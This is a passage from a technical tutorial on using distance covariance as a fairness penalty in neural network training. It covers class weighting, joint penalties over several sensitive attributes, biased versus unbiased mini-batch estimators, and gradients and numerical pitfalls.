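where r is the number of coordinates in the label. For labels 0 and 1 and a batch of 128, h is 0.40, and a sample from the other class gets 4.5% of the weight of a sample from the same class. That sounds harmless. But if a class makes up 10% of the batch, the other class is nine times as numerous and supplies 29% of the weight in the rare class's estimate. Some marginal dependence then enters a penalty that should be purely conditional. Coding the classes as −1 and 1 doubles the distance between them and makes the mixing negligible.

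The problem is worse with many classes. One-hot labels for 28 occupations have r = 28, which gives h = 0.79 for a batch of 256. If the occupations were equally common, 84% of the weight around each sample would come from other occupations. The kernel makes more sense for a continuous label such as income, where few people share a value. For distinct classes, it is simpler to separate the samples by class.

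### Conditioning class by class

Shi and colleagues do that. Within each class they average a function of four samples over every possible subset of four:

$$q = \frac14\sum_{i\ne j} a_{ij}b_{ij} + \frac1{24}\Big(\sum_{i\ne j} a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\ne j} b_{ij}\Big) - \frac14\sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}b_{ij}\Big)$$

The sums run over the four samples, and q is an unbiased estimate of the class's dCov². An unbiased estimate needs at least four samples because the distance formula contains the product of two separate averages, which takes two pairs with no person in common.

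If class k has $n_k$ samples in the batch and the estimate for it is $\widehat{\mathrm{dCov}}{}^2_k$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{k:\,n_k\ge 4} \frac{\binom{n_k}{4}}{\sum_j \binom{n_j}{4}}\;\widehat{\mathrm{dCov}}{}^2_k$$

Each class's weight is its share of the four-sample subsets that lie within a single class. The whole penalty is therefore a plain average of q over all such subsets, which looks like a neutral choice.

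It isn't neutral towards rare classes. The number of subsets grows roughly with the fourth power of $n_k$, so in the population the weight of a class with frequency $\rho_k$ is

$$v_k = \frac{\rho_k^4}{\sum_j \rho_j^4}$$

With two classes at 90% and 10%, the rare class gets 0.0001/0.6562, or about 0.015%, of the weight. A batch of 128 with 13 samples from the rare class has 715 subsets of four from that class and about 6.9 million from the common class. The rare class's dCov² would have to be 6,561 times as large as the common class's to add as much to the penalty. Raising λ to compensate would increase the penalty on the common class by the same factor.

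The kernel version weights the classes even more unevenly. It includes the fourth power of the label density, which has the same effect, and the sum over u adds another factor of $\rho_k$. With a narrow bandwidth, the weights grow with the fifth power of class frequency, and the class with 10% of the samples gets 0.0017% of the total weight.

The choice of positive weights would not matter if training drove the total penalty to zero, because the total is zero only if every class's dCov² is zero. In practice training stops well short of zero, and an encoder can reach a very low penalty while the rare class's vectors still reveal gender. Shi and colleagues prove that, for a given total penalty, the possible gap between the groups' average scores in class k grows with $1/\sqrt{v_k}$.

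They also discuss equal weights, 1/K for each of K classes, which protect rare classes much better but make the penalty harder to control. Another of their bounds concerns how much more dependence a trained encoder can have than the best possible encoder for the same λ. One part of that bound is proportional to $\sum_k v_k/\rho_k$, which becomes large when a rare class has a large weight. For classes at 90% and 10%, the weightings compare as follows, with weights proportional to class size added as a compromise:

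| Class weights | Rare class's share of the penalty | Factor in its gap bound, $1/\sqrt{v_k}$ | Factor in the training bound, $\sum_k v_k/\rho_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-sample subsets | 0.015% | 81 | 1.1 |
| Proportional to class size | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Equal | 50% | 1.4 | 5.6 |

With equal weights, half of the penalty in a single batch would depend on 13 samples. If 14.6% of them were women, as among the surgeons in the biographies, the penalty would compare about two women with eleven men, and in about one batch in eight, none of the 13 would be women. The gradient from a class this small would be mostly noise.

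Shi and colleagues don't consider either weighting better in general and advise choosing by which classes need protection. Their own evaluation on the biographies suggests using equal weights, or at least weights that rise less steeply with class frequency than the fourth power. They summarise the gap between women and men as a root mean square over the 28 occupations, which counts a rare occupation as much as a common one. With the fourth power, an occupation with 30% of the biographies would have 810,000 times the weight in the training penalty of one with 1%.

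### Several sensitive attributes

A representation can be independent of gender and of age separately but still depend on the two combined. Suppose half the people are women and half are under 40, with no relation between gender and age. Let the representation R be 1 for women under 40 and men of 40 or over, and 0 for everyone else, which makes it the exclusive-or of the two attributes. R is 1 for half of each gender and half of each age group, so both distance covariances are zero, yet anyone who knows a person's age can work out their gender from R.

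A classifier can, for instance, favour younger women and older men while treating women and men equally overall. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) called this fairness gerrymandering. The obvious penalty for several attributes, the sum of the separate distance covariances for each attribute, cannot detect it.

Lee and colleagues reject the sum for this reason and instead join the attributes into one vector. Their penalty, CCdCov (concatenated distance covariance), is the ordinary distance covariance between the predictions and this vector. It works equally well with R in place of the predictions. Its population value is zero only under joint independence from all the attributes, which implies independence from every subset of them, including each attribute alone.

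The joint penalty differs from the sum of separate ones only because of the square root in Euclidean distance. Adding up separate distance covariances is equivalent to using Manhattan distance between two people's attributes, which fails on the exclusive-or pattern, as the previous section showed. With Euclidean distance, two people who differ in both gender and age are √2 apart instead of 2, and dCov² for the exclusive-or is 0.073. Lee and colleagues give a continuous version, where one variable is the sign of the product of two independent normal variables. In 1,000 simulated samples, the separate estimates were 0.0003 and −0.0005, and the joint estimate was 0.047.

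However, concatenation gives some forms of dependence more weight than others. If R copied gender, dCov² with the joined vector would be 0.177, more than twice the value for the exclusive-or, although R is a function of the attributes in both cases. One-hot vectors for the four combinations would give 0.177 in both cases. But each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations, and a continuous attribute such as age would have to be divided into bands.

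Categorical and continuous attributes can be combined in one vector, but their scales then affect the penalty. In an experiment on criminal defendants aged 18 to 96, Lee and colleagues code gender as 0 or 1, ethnicity as a one-hot vector and age as a number rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two people of different ethnicity are therefore at least √2 apart, while a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old who are otherwise alike are 0.13 apart. Stretching the age coordinate would make the penalty more sensitive to age, so the choice of scales implicitly sets how much weight each attribute gets.

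Their other penalty is joint distance covariance, or JdCov, which Chakraborty and Zhang introduced in 2019 to test whether several variables are all independent of one another. For a representation and two attributes it is

$$\mathrm{JdCov}^2 = \mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Z_1)+\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Z_2)+\mathrm{dCov}^2(Z_1,Z_2)-\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_R\,\delta_{Z_1}\,\delta_{Z_2}\big]$$

where each δ is the centred distance between the same two people. The last term picks up the exclusive-or, for which it adds 0.125. Its minus sign is essential. The estimator in Lee and colleagues' appendix multiplies the centred distances without changing their sign, and with that formula the exclusive-or would lower the penalty by 0.125.

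JdCov also includes the dependence between the attributes themselves, which training cannot change. Lee and colleagues argue that JdCov therefore cannot reach zero when the attributes are related, and that this makes training unstable at large λ. The argument seems incomplete, because if R is independent of the pair of attributes, every term containing R is zero in the population and the remaining term is a constant with no gradient.

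### What the joint penalties did in experiments

Lee and colleagues tested both joint penalties on two datasets. One was COMPAS, which records whether US defendants reoffended within two years. The sensitive attributes were gender, ethnicity in four categories, and age. In a preliminary run without age, they penalised only dependence on whether a defendant was Caucasian. The gap between Caucasian and other defendants narrowed, but differences by gender and among the other ethnicities remained.

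The researchers measured the effect of the joint penalties by calculating the share of variance in predictions that lay between the averages for different combinations of attributes. On the test data, this share fell from 25% without a penalty to 9% with CCdCov and 10% with JdCov. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2% with CCdCov and 64.6% with JdCov. Statistical tests still rejected independence in both cases, which the researchers expected because they had chosen moderate values of λ.

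The second dataset contains 100,000 motor insurance policies, and the task was to predict the number of property-damage claims. The sensitive attributes were gender and region (ten regions), and the network received neither as an input. The share fell from 8.1% to 0.6% with either penalty, and accuracy dropped slightly. Averages can agree while distributions differ, so Lee and colleagues also compared the whole distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It fell by 94% with CCdCov on the insurance data and by 84% on COMPAS.

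The experiments don't show which joint penalty is better. At equal levels of fairness, JdCov gave more accurate predictions on COMPAS, and CCdCov did on the insurance data. The predicted instability under JdCov was slight. On COMPAS, where age and ethnicity are strongly related, its divergence rose from 0.0191 to 0.0196 as λ went from 40 to 80, still below CCdCov's 0.0212 at 80. The case for CCdCov is simpler, because CCdCov measures only the dependence that the designer wants to remove.

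Combinations of attributes with few samples caused more difficulty than the choice of formula. COMPAS has about 5,000 training samples but fewer than 20 Hispanic men of any given age, and differences persisted among the youngest and oldest defendants even when λ was raised from 25 to 60. Lee and colleagues then duplicated samples until every combination of age, gender and ethnicity in the training data had at least 30. This evened out the predictions, but the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities rose from 0.218 to 0.233 on the validation data. Duplication also can't help with combinations missing from the training data. Hispanic men aged 83 appeared only in the validation set, and the predicted reoffending rate for older Hispanic men stayed at zero.

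Shi and colleagues applied a joint penalty to the representation itself, within each class, using celebrity photographs and three binary attributes: gender, black hair and pale skin. Sharing one penalty among three attributes usually weakened its effect on each. When the task was to recognise wavy hair, the joint penalty reduced the gap in within-class accuracy between women and men from 29 to 12 points, while a penalty on gender alone reduced it to 3.5. Pale skin was one exception when the task was to recognise young people, with a gap of 2.0 points under the joint penalty and 6.6 under the single one. Shi and colleagues measured gaps only for one attribute at a time, not among the eight combinations of attributes, and they warn that small gaps for each attribute do not limit the gaps among combinations.

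## Estimating the dependence from a mini-batch

The formulas for dCov² contain averages over a whole population, but a training step has only the n people in one mini-batch. Researchers use two estimators, one biased and one unbiased. Huang and Liu penalise the biased one. Shi and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, penalise the unbiased one. Both estimators approach the population value as n grows, but at the batch sizes common in training they can differ by more than the dependence being estimated.

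### The biased estimator

The calculation starts from two n × n matrices of distances, $a_{ij}=|R_i-R_j|$ and $b_{ij}=|Z_i-Z_j|$. Double centring applies the centring from the population formula to each matrix, using its row, column and overall means:

$$A_{ij} = a_{ij}-\bar a_i-\bar a_j+\bar a$$

The matrix B comes from the distances $b_{ij}$ in the same way. The estimate is the mean of the elementwise products:

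$$\mathrm{dCov}^2_V = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}$$

Putting A in both places gives the distance variance of R, and putting B in both places gives that of Z.

The biased estimate is the dCov² of a population consisting of only these n people, so it is never negative and obeys the same upper limits as the population value. Çamkiran (2023) proves in *The maximum distance covariance of bounded random vectors* that dCov² is at most a quarter of the product of the largest distance in R and the largest distance in Z. If gender is coded 0 and 1 and no two representations are more than 1 apart, neither the population value nor the biased estimate can exceed 1/4.

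A formula copied from a paper may have the wrong diagonal. *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (Huo and Székely, 2014) and *Improved distance correlation estimation* (Monroy-Castillo, Jácome and Cao, 2024) both mistakenly print the biased version with zeros on the diagonal of $A$. The correct entry is $A_{ii}=\bar a-2\bar a_i$. With zeros instead, the rows of $A$ no longer sum to zero and the estimate can be negative.

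### The unbiased estimator

The unbiased version does put zeros on the diagonal, and it compensates by changing the divisors. For i ≠ j,

$$\tilde A_{ij} = a_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}a_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}a_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}a_{kl}$$

and the estimate is

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2_U = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde A_{ij}\tilde B_{ij}$$

*Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) introduced this adjustment, called U-centring, which keeps the row sums at zero. The divisor n(n−3) is zero for three people, which fits the minimum of four samples.

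Shi and colleagues write the same estimator as an average of their function q over every subset of four samples. Huo and Székely proved that the two forms agree, which saves a great deal of work. A batch of 128 has about 10.7 million subsets of four but only 16,384 matrix entries. They also give a version that needs no centring at all:

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2_U = \frac{\sum_{i\ne j} a_{ij}b_{ij}}{n(n-3)}-\frac{2\sum_i a_{i\cdot}\,b_{i\cdot}}{n(n-2)(n-3)}+\frac{a_{\cdot\cdot}\,b_{\cdot\cdot}}{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}$$

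Here $a_{i\cdot}$ is the sum of row i and $a_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the sum of the whole matrix.

### Four people by hand

Suppose a batch contains four people with gender Z = (0, 1, 0, 1) and a one-coordinate representation R = (0, 0, 1, 1). Each gender then has one person at R = 0 and one at R = 1.

Every row of either distance matrix contains two zeros and two ones, so all the means are 1/2. Double centring turns each distance of 1 into 1/2 and each distance of 0 into −1/2, including those on the diagonal. The products are therefore all 1/4 or −1/4:

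- The four diagonal products are each 1/4 and add up to 1.
- Two pairs of people differ in both R and Z. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so they contribute 4 × 1/4 = 1.
- The other four pairs differ in only one of the two, and contribute 8 × (−1/4) = −2.

The total is 0, and so is the biased estimate. (With zeros on the diagonal, it would have been −1/16.)

For the unbiased estimate, each row sum is 2 and the overall sum is 8, so U-centring subtracts 2/2 + 2/2 − 8/6 = 2/3 from every off-diagonal distance. A distance of 1 becomes 1/3 and a distance of 0 becomes −2/3. The four ordered pairs that differ in both variables contribute 1/9 each, and the eight that differ in only one contribute −2/9 each. The total is −4/3, and dividing by n(n−3) = 4 gives an estimate of −1/3.

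If R equals Z instead, the biased estimate is 1/4 and the unbiased estimate is 2/3. Çamkiran uses this case to show that the unbiased estimate can exceed the population maximum.

Neither −1/3 nor 2/3 is a possible value of dCov², so the unbiased estimator looks worse at first. Its advantage appears on average. There are six ways to give two of the four people R = 0 and the other two R = 1. If R is independent of gender, all six are equally likely, and a fair estimator should average 0 over them:

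| Arrangement of R | Biased | Unbiased | Unbiased, negatives set to 0 | Unbiased, absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches Z or its mirror image (2 of 6) | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Evenly spread over both genders (4 of 6) | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Average** | **1/12** | **0** | **2/9** | **4/9** |

In a small batch, R and Z can appear dependent by chance. The unbiased estimator offsets this by taking negative values on batches that show less dependence than expected by chance. The biased estimator is never negative, so the chance dependence does not average out.

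Negative values are therefore common. In simulations by Monroy-Castillo and colleagues, about 60% of the unbiased estimates were negative when the variables were independent. The share exceeds half because the distribution is skewed, with many values slightly below zero and a few well above it.

Negative estimates have no real square root, which is a problem for a statistician who wants to report dCor. Monroy-Castillo and colleagues consider replacing them with zero or with their absolute value. The table shows that either replacement would be a mistake in a training loss, since both give averages further from zero than the biased estimator's. Taking the absolute value would even lower the loss when the encoder moves a negative estimate up towards zero. Lee and colleagues leave negative values unchanged, having found that they were only marginally below zero in sufficiently large samples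 and did not harm the optimisation.

### How large the bias is

The biased estimator is a combination of three averages, just like the distance formula for the population:

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2_V = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}b_{ij}+\bar a\,\bar b-\frac{2}{n^3}\sum_{i,j,k}a_{ij}b_{ik}$$

Let α be the population mean distance $\mathbb{E}|R-R'|$ and β the mean distance $\mathbb{E}|Z-Z'|$. If R and Z are independent, every product of two nonzero distances has expected value αβ, so it is enough to count how many products are not automatically zero:

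- In the sum of $a_{ij}b_{ij}$, the n terms with i = j vanish, which leaves a share of (n−1)/n.
- Each of the means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ includes n zeros on the diagonal, so their product has expected value αβ(n−1)²/n².
- In the triple sum, j and k must each differ from i, which again leaves a share of (n−1)²/n².

Adding these up gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dCov}^2_V\big]=\alpha\beta\left[\frac{n-1}{n}+\frac{(n-1)^2}{n^2}-\frac{2(n-1)^2}{n^2}\right]=\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\alpha\beta$$

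which is the result that Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, state for independent variables. The four-person example agrees with it. The mean distance between different people there is 2/3 in both variables, and 3/16 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/12.

This happens because the estimator also compares each person with themselves. Those comparisons give a distance of zero in both R and Z, and small distances in both variables for the same pair are a sign of dependence.

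The bias is roughly αβ/n, which can be larger than the real dependence. In the earlier example of two equally large groups with equal means but variances of 1 and 4, dCov² was 0.023 and the mean distance was 1.74. A representation with the same mean distance but no information about gender would have an average estimated dCov² of 0.026 in batches of 32.

The bias of the mini-batch estimate can change sign under strong dependence. Székely and Rizzo give the estimate's expected value for the general case. With R = Z, equal groups and four randomly drawn people, it is 0.164, below the true value of 0.25. Subtracting αβ/n from every estimate would therefore not remove the bias.

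Averaging the biased estimate over more batches doesn't reduce its bias; only larger batches do. Suppose R is a single coordinate equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of gender, and the two gender groups are equally large. In batches of 128, the estimate has a mean of 0.0019 and a standard deviation of about 0.0028, so the bias is hard to notice in any one batch. Averaging over 1,000 batches reduces the noise to about 0.0001, but the bias is still 0.0019.

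The bias matters in training because α depends on the encoder. Even when R carries no information about gender, the biased penalty adds about λαβ/n to the loss, and the encoder can reduce this term by shrinking its vectors while the head again compensates. Shrinking also lowers the unbiased dCov², but only in proportion to the remaining dependence.

The bias also matters if λ is updated during training. After each pass through the data, Huang and Liu increase λ by a multiple of the average batch estimate. Since the biased estimate is never negative, λ can only rise, and it would keep rising even after the predictions had become independent of the sensitive attribute.

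### Long vectors

With hundreds of coordinates, the bias can outweigh the dependence being measured. Székely and Rizzo study vectors whose coordinates are independent and identically distributed. The squared distance between two such vectors is a sum of one term per coordinate, so by the law of large numbers, the n vectors become almost equidistant as the number of coordinates grows.

Suppose that all distances in R between different people equal some number c. The row means and the overall mean are all c(n−1)/n, so $A_{ij}=c/n$ off the diagonal and $A_{ii}=c/n-c$ on it. The distance variance is then

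$$\mathrm{dVar}^2_V(R)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n(n-1)\frac{c^2}{n^2}+n\,\frac{c^2(n-1)^2}{n^2}\right]=\frac{c^2(n-1)}{n^2}$$

For dCov², the constant c/n contributes nothing because the entries of B sum to zero. What remains is −c times the sum of B's diagonal, which is $-n\bar b$, so

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2_V(R,Z)=\frac{c\,\bar b}{n}$$

If half the batch are women, $\bar b=1/2$ and dVar²(Z) = 1/4. The distance correlation is

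$$\mathrm{dCor}^2_V=\frac{c/(2n)}{\tfrac12\,c\sqrt{n-1}/n}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

This result doesn't depend on who is a woman and who is a man. It also holds for groups of unequal size, because with shares p and q, $\bar b$ and the square root of dVar²(Z) both equal 2pq and cancel. The formula gives 0.18 for a batch of 32, 0.13 for 64 and 0.06 for 256. A reader could easily mistake any of these values for a weak dependence on gender.

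Real vectors are only nearly equidistant, and the small differences in their distances contain the information about gender. Suppose a representation has 512 coordinates of independent standard normal noise and one more that records gender as 0 or 1. A head can read gender from that last coordinate without error. Yet the average distance between two people's representations is about 32, and it is only 0.016 larger when their genders differ than when they match. The population dCov² is 0.0039.

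In a batch of 32 women and 32 men, the biased estimate averages 0.254. Shuffling the gender labels, which removes all the dependence, lowers it only to 0.250. Encoding gender perfectly in the representation raises biased dCor² by only about 0.002, from a baseline of 0.124.

The unbiased estimate averages 0.0039 here, as it should, but its standard deviation is about 0.008, so we learn little from a single batch. Averaging over 100 batches reduces the standard deviation to 0.0008, which is small enough to detect the dependence. When the distances are exactly equal, U-centring makes every entry of Ã zero. The unbiased dCov² and the distance variance are then both 0, so the ratio dCor² is undefined.

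According to Székely and Rizzo, the biased dCor² approaches 1 for a fixed sample size as the number of coordinates in both variables grows, even when the variables are independent. They generated pairs of independent samples with n = 30 and found a dCor of 0.43 with one coordinate in each variable, 0.84 with eight, 0.97 with 64 and 0.998 with 1,024. The version built on an unbiased estimator stayed between −0.12 and 0.12 throughout. In the fairness setting, the limit is 1/√(n−1) instead of 1 because a code for gender has only one coordinate.

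Trained networks produce correlated coordinates, so distances between representations vary more than in these examples and the effect is weaker, by an amount that depends on the network. A simple check is to shuffle the sensitive attribute within the batch and recompute the estimate. If the value hardly changes, the original estimate was mostly bias.

### Why batches suit dCov² better than dCor²

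Mini-batch training works well if its noisy gradients are right on average. For a fixed encoder with parameters θ, the unbiased estimate averages to the population dCov² over random batches. Because this is true for every θ, it is also true of the derivatives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{batch}}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{dCov}^2_U\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{dCov}^2(R_\theta,Z)$$

In practice, the batches come from a finite training set. The average of the unbiased estimate over all batches of a given size equals the unbiased estimate for the whole training set, because every subset of four people belongs to the same number of batches. Small batches therefore make the steps noisier but don't change what training minimises. With the biased estimator, what training minimises depends on the batch size.

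The ratio dCor² lacks this property, even when the estimates of all three terms in it are unbiased, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Suppose two batches both give a dCov² of 0.02, while the square root in the denominator is 0.05 in one and 0.20 in the other. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.25, but dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives 0.16. The gradients are affected in the same way, and batches with a small denominator influence them most.

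Zhen, Meng and colleagues, in *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, nevertheless average the ratio over mini-batches (128 images in one experiment) to train networks whose features differ from one another. Their convergence argument covers a related problem, minimising the numerator while keeping the two distance variances below a limit, but they report that plain gradient descent worked well enough in practice. The ratio can thus work as a penalty, but its batch average doesn't estimate the population dCor². To report dCor² for a finished encoder, it is better to average the unbiased estimates of the numerator and the two distance variances over many batches before computing the ratio once.

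For a single batch, the unbiased estimator isn't always more accurate. Monroy-Castillo and colleagues compared the mean squared errors of the biased and unbiased estimates of dCor and found that neither was consistently smaller. They propose a weighted average of the two, with weights obtained by resampling the data many times, which makes sense for a single dataset. In training, resampling at every step would take a lot of computation, and the weighted average would keep part of the bias, whereas the extra noise of the unbiased estimator averages out over thousands of steps.

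Software packages differ in whether they return dCor or dCor², which adds to the confusion between the two. According to Monroy-Castillo and colleagues, the R package `energy` has both a function `dcor`, which returns the biased estimate of dCor, and a function `bcdcor`, which returns the unbiased estimate of dCor².

### How large a batch should be

Huang and Liu prove a bound on the error of the biased estimator and suggest that it indicates roughly what batch size a given accuracy requires. For variables without heavy tails and any tolerance ε,

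$$P\big(|\mathrm{dCov}^2_V-\mathrm{dCov}^2|>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\frac{C}{n}+n\,C_\varepsilon\exp\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{n}{\log n}}\right)$$

The bound shows that the estimate converges, but it can't be used to choose the batch size n, because the theorem gives no values for C and $C_\varepsilon$. Even if both were 1, the right-hand side would be 0.76 for a batch of 128 and 1.28 for a batch of 64, and the second value is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

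The true constants are far less favourable. In the proof, the tolerance ε multiplies the square root inside the exponential, and the product is divided by 32 times a constant that describes the spread of the data. If that constant is 1 and ε is 0.01, the exponential term exceeds 1 until n passes 100 billion. The bound for the conditional version adds an error term proportional to the squared kernel bandwidth, again with an unknown constant.

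Huang and Liu's proof uses a standard inequality for averages over subsets, which can also be applied directly to the unbiased estimator. If R and Z each take only the values 0 and 1, the estimate for any four people lies between −1/3 and 2/3, so the inequality guarantees an error below 0.05 with 95% probability once n reaches about 3,000.

Worst-case bounds are far too cautious to be of much help in choosing a batch size. Huo and Székely describe the distribution that the unbiased estimate approaches under independence. For two balanced binary variables, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.35/n, which at n = 128 is 0.003, a small fraction of the maximum of 0.25. It is more informative to freeze the encoder, compute the estimate on a few dozen batches and see how much it varies.

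### Memory and time

Computing all distances takes time proportional to n² times the number of coordinates, and storing them takes memory proportional to n². Both are small for a mini-batch. A distance matrix for 128 people takes 64 kilobytes in the usual 32-bit format, and one for 1,024 people takes 4 megabytes.

The training times that Huang and Liu report support this, although they penalised predictions, which have fewer coordinates than most representations. Training on the celebrity photographs took 44 minutes 38 seconds without a penalty and one minute longer with distance covariance. The conditional version, which also needs a matrix of kernel weights, took about 55 minutes. On a table of census records, the penalty lengthened training from 56 to 59 seconds.

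A distance matrix has n² entries, which becomes a problem when computing the distance correlation over a whole dataset. One matrix for all 397,340 biographies would take about 630 gigabytes.

Huo and Székely found a much faster method for the case where R and Z are both single numbers. It rests on sorting. Once the values $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are in order, the sum of the distances from person i to everyone else is

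$$a_{i\cdot}=\sum_{l}x_l+(2\alpha_i-n)\,x_i-2\beta_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the number of values smaller than $x_i$ and $\beta_i$ is their sum. Running totals supply both, so no matrix is necessary. The sum of the products $a_{ij}b_{ij}$ takes more care, since it depends on whether R and Z rank each pair of people in the same order, but a similar method handles it. The total time grows as n log n and the memory as n. On a 2011-era laptop processor, the direct method ran out of memory at 4,096 samples, while the fast one handled more than a million.

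This method suits a single predicted score and a sensitive attribute such as age or binary gender. It doesn't apply to a representation with hundreds of coordinates, because such vectors have no natural order to sort by. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation* (2017) describes an independence test by Huang and Huo that handles such vectors by projecting them onto random directions. Averaging the unbiased estimate over many random batches is simpler and needs only enough memory for one batch.

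## Turning the estimate into a training loss

Automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of dCov² from code for the estimate, but deriving the gradient by hand shows how the penalty moves the representation and where the computation can fail.

### The gradient for one person's vector

The biased estimate is the mean of $A_{ij}B_{ij}$, where A and B are the centred distance matrices of R and Z. Only one of them needs centring. Every row and column of B sums to zero, so subtracting row and column means from the distances $a_{ij}$ has no effect on the total:

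$$\mathrm{dCov}^2_V=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}B_{ij}$$

*Supervised Dimensionality Reduction via Distance Correlation Maximization* (Vepakomma, Tonde and Elgammal, 2016) uses the same step for squared distances. The step helps here because B depends only on the sensitive attribute, so B stays constant during training and only the distances $a_{ij}$ change with the encoder.

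If one vector $R_k$ moves slightly, only its distances to the other vectors change. The derivative of $|R_k-R_j|$ with respect to $R_k$ is the unit vector pointing from $R_j$ to $R_k$:

$$u_{kj}=\frac{R_k-R_j}{|R_k-R_j|}$$

Each of these distances appears twice in the matrix, once in row k and once in column k, so

$$\nabla_{R_k}\,\mathrm{dCov}^2_V=\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{j\neq k}B_{kj}\,u_{kj}$$

The unbiased estimator has the same gradient with the U-centred matrix $\tilde B$ in place of B and n(n−3) in place of n².

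The earlier batch of four people provides a check on the gradient. When R equals Z, the estimate is 1/4. Person 1 has Z = 0 and R = 0, and the two people of the other gender have R = 1. For each of those two, B is 1/2 and u is −1, so the products sum to −1 and the gradient for person 1 is 2/16 × (−1) = −1/8. If all four people move 0.01 towards the other group, the estimate should fall by 4 × 0.01 × 1/8 = 0.005, from 0.25 to 0.245. Computing the estimate directly with the groups 0.98 apart also gives 0.245.

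### Attraction between groups, repulsion within them

With two equally large groups coded 0 and 1, $B_{kj}$ is 1/2 for people from different groups and −1/2 for people from the same group. Gradient descent therefore pulls $R_k$ toward the vector of each person in the other group and pushes it away from the vector of each other person in its own group. Each pull or push has the same strength, 1/n², regardless of the distance between the two vectors.

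The repulsion makes the penalty a measure of dependence. Attraction alone would favour collapsing all the representations to a single point. When both forces are present, they cancel on average once the two groups have the same distribution, whatever that distribution is.

In a representation with one coordinate, the unit vectors are +1 and −1, so only the order of the people matters. A person at position x moves in proportion to F_own(x) − F_other(x), the difference between the shares of the two groups that lie below x. In the earlier example, both groups had mean 0, but one had variance 1 and the other variance 4. At x = 2, 97.7% of the narrow group and 84.1% of the wide group lie below. A member of the wide group there moves inwards, and a member of the narrow group moves outwards by the same amount. The penalty therefore brings the spreads closer together even though the means are already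 equal.

The weights in B depend on the groups' shares, p and q. The weight is 2pq for a mixed pair, −2q² for two people from the group with share p, and −2p² for two people from the other group. Among the surgeons in the biographies, 14.6% are women. If all the men's vectors lie in the same direction from one woman's vector, their combined pull on it is 0.43/n, while the corresponding pull of the women on one man's vector is 0.07/n. With equal groups, both would be 0.5/n. The penalty therefore tends to adjust each vector in the smaller group more than each vector in the larger one. The total pulls on the two groups are equal and opposite, so the penalty alone never moves the average vector of the batch.

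The penalty would move the vectors this way if each could move freely. In a network, the same encoder produces all the vectors, and its parameters are also trained to reduce the prediction loss.

The repulsion makes the penalty non-convex. For the four people with Z = (0, 1, 0, 1), the representations (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) both have a biased estimate of 0, but their average, (0, ½, 1, ½), has an estimate of 1/16. A convex function could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. So Kasieczka and Shih's claim that their penalty keeps the training objective convex, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck, isn't literally true. Their broader point still holds, since training only has to minimise one loss, whereas an adversarial method has to find a point where one network's loss is low and the other's is high.

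### Numerical traps

The unit vector $u_{kj}$ is undefined when two vectors are identical, which happens in every batch because the diagonal of the distance matrix compares each person with themselves. Code that computes a distance as the square root of a squared length will multiply an infinite derivative by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number"). A single NaN can ruin all the encoder's parameters in one update. Multiplying the diagonal by zero afterwards doesn't help, since zero times NaN is NaN. Two different people can also have identical vectors, for instance if the training data contain duplicated samples like those that Lee and colleagues added for rare combinations of attributes.

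A simple guard is to add a small constant ε inside the root:

$$a_{kj}=\sqrt{|R_k-R_j|^2+\varepsilon}$$

With ε added under the square root, the gradient of the distance is zero for coinciding vectors and nearly a unit vector once the distance is well above √ε, which is 10⁻⁶ for ε = 10⁻¹². Alternatively, one can replace zero squared distances with ones before taking the root and set those entries back to zero afterwards.

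Rounding causes a related problem. Programs often compute squared distances with the identity $|R_i-R_j|^2=|R_i|^2+|R_j|^2-2\langle R_i,R_j\rangle$, because subtracting every vector from every other one takes about 200 megabytes for a batch of 256 vectors with 768 coordinates. But the identity subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. If all 768 coordinates are near 10 in absolute value, the squared lengths are about 77,000, and neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.008 apart. Two identical vectors can then appear to be 0.09 apart, or have a slightly negative squared distance, whose square root is NaN. Subtracting the batch mean from all vectors first usually reduces the error, and replacing negative squared distances with zero before adding ε prevents the NaN.

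Another mistake is to penalise dCov instead of dCov². The derivative of a square root is infinite at zero, the value the penalty is meant to reach. Consider two normal groups with variance 1 whose means differ by a small amount t. Their energy distance, to which dCov² is proportional, is about 0.56t², so the gradient of dCov² shrinks as the groups approach each other. The gradient of dCov stays about the same size until the groups coincide and then abruptly changes sign, so training steps tend to overshoot. Kasieczka and Shih mention that the power of the distance correlation could also be tuned, but they used the square and did not explore other powers in much detail.

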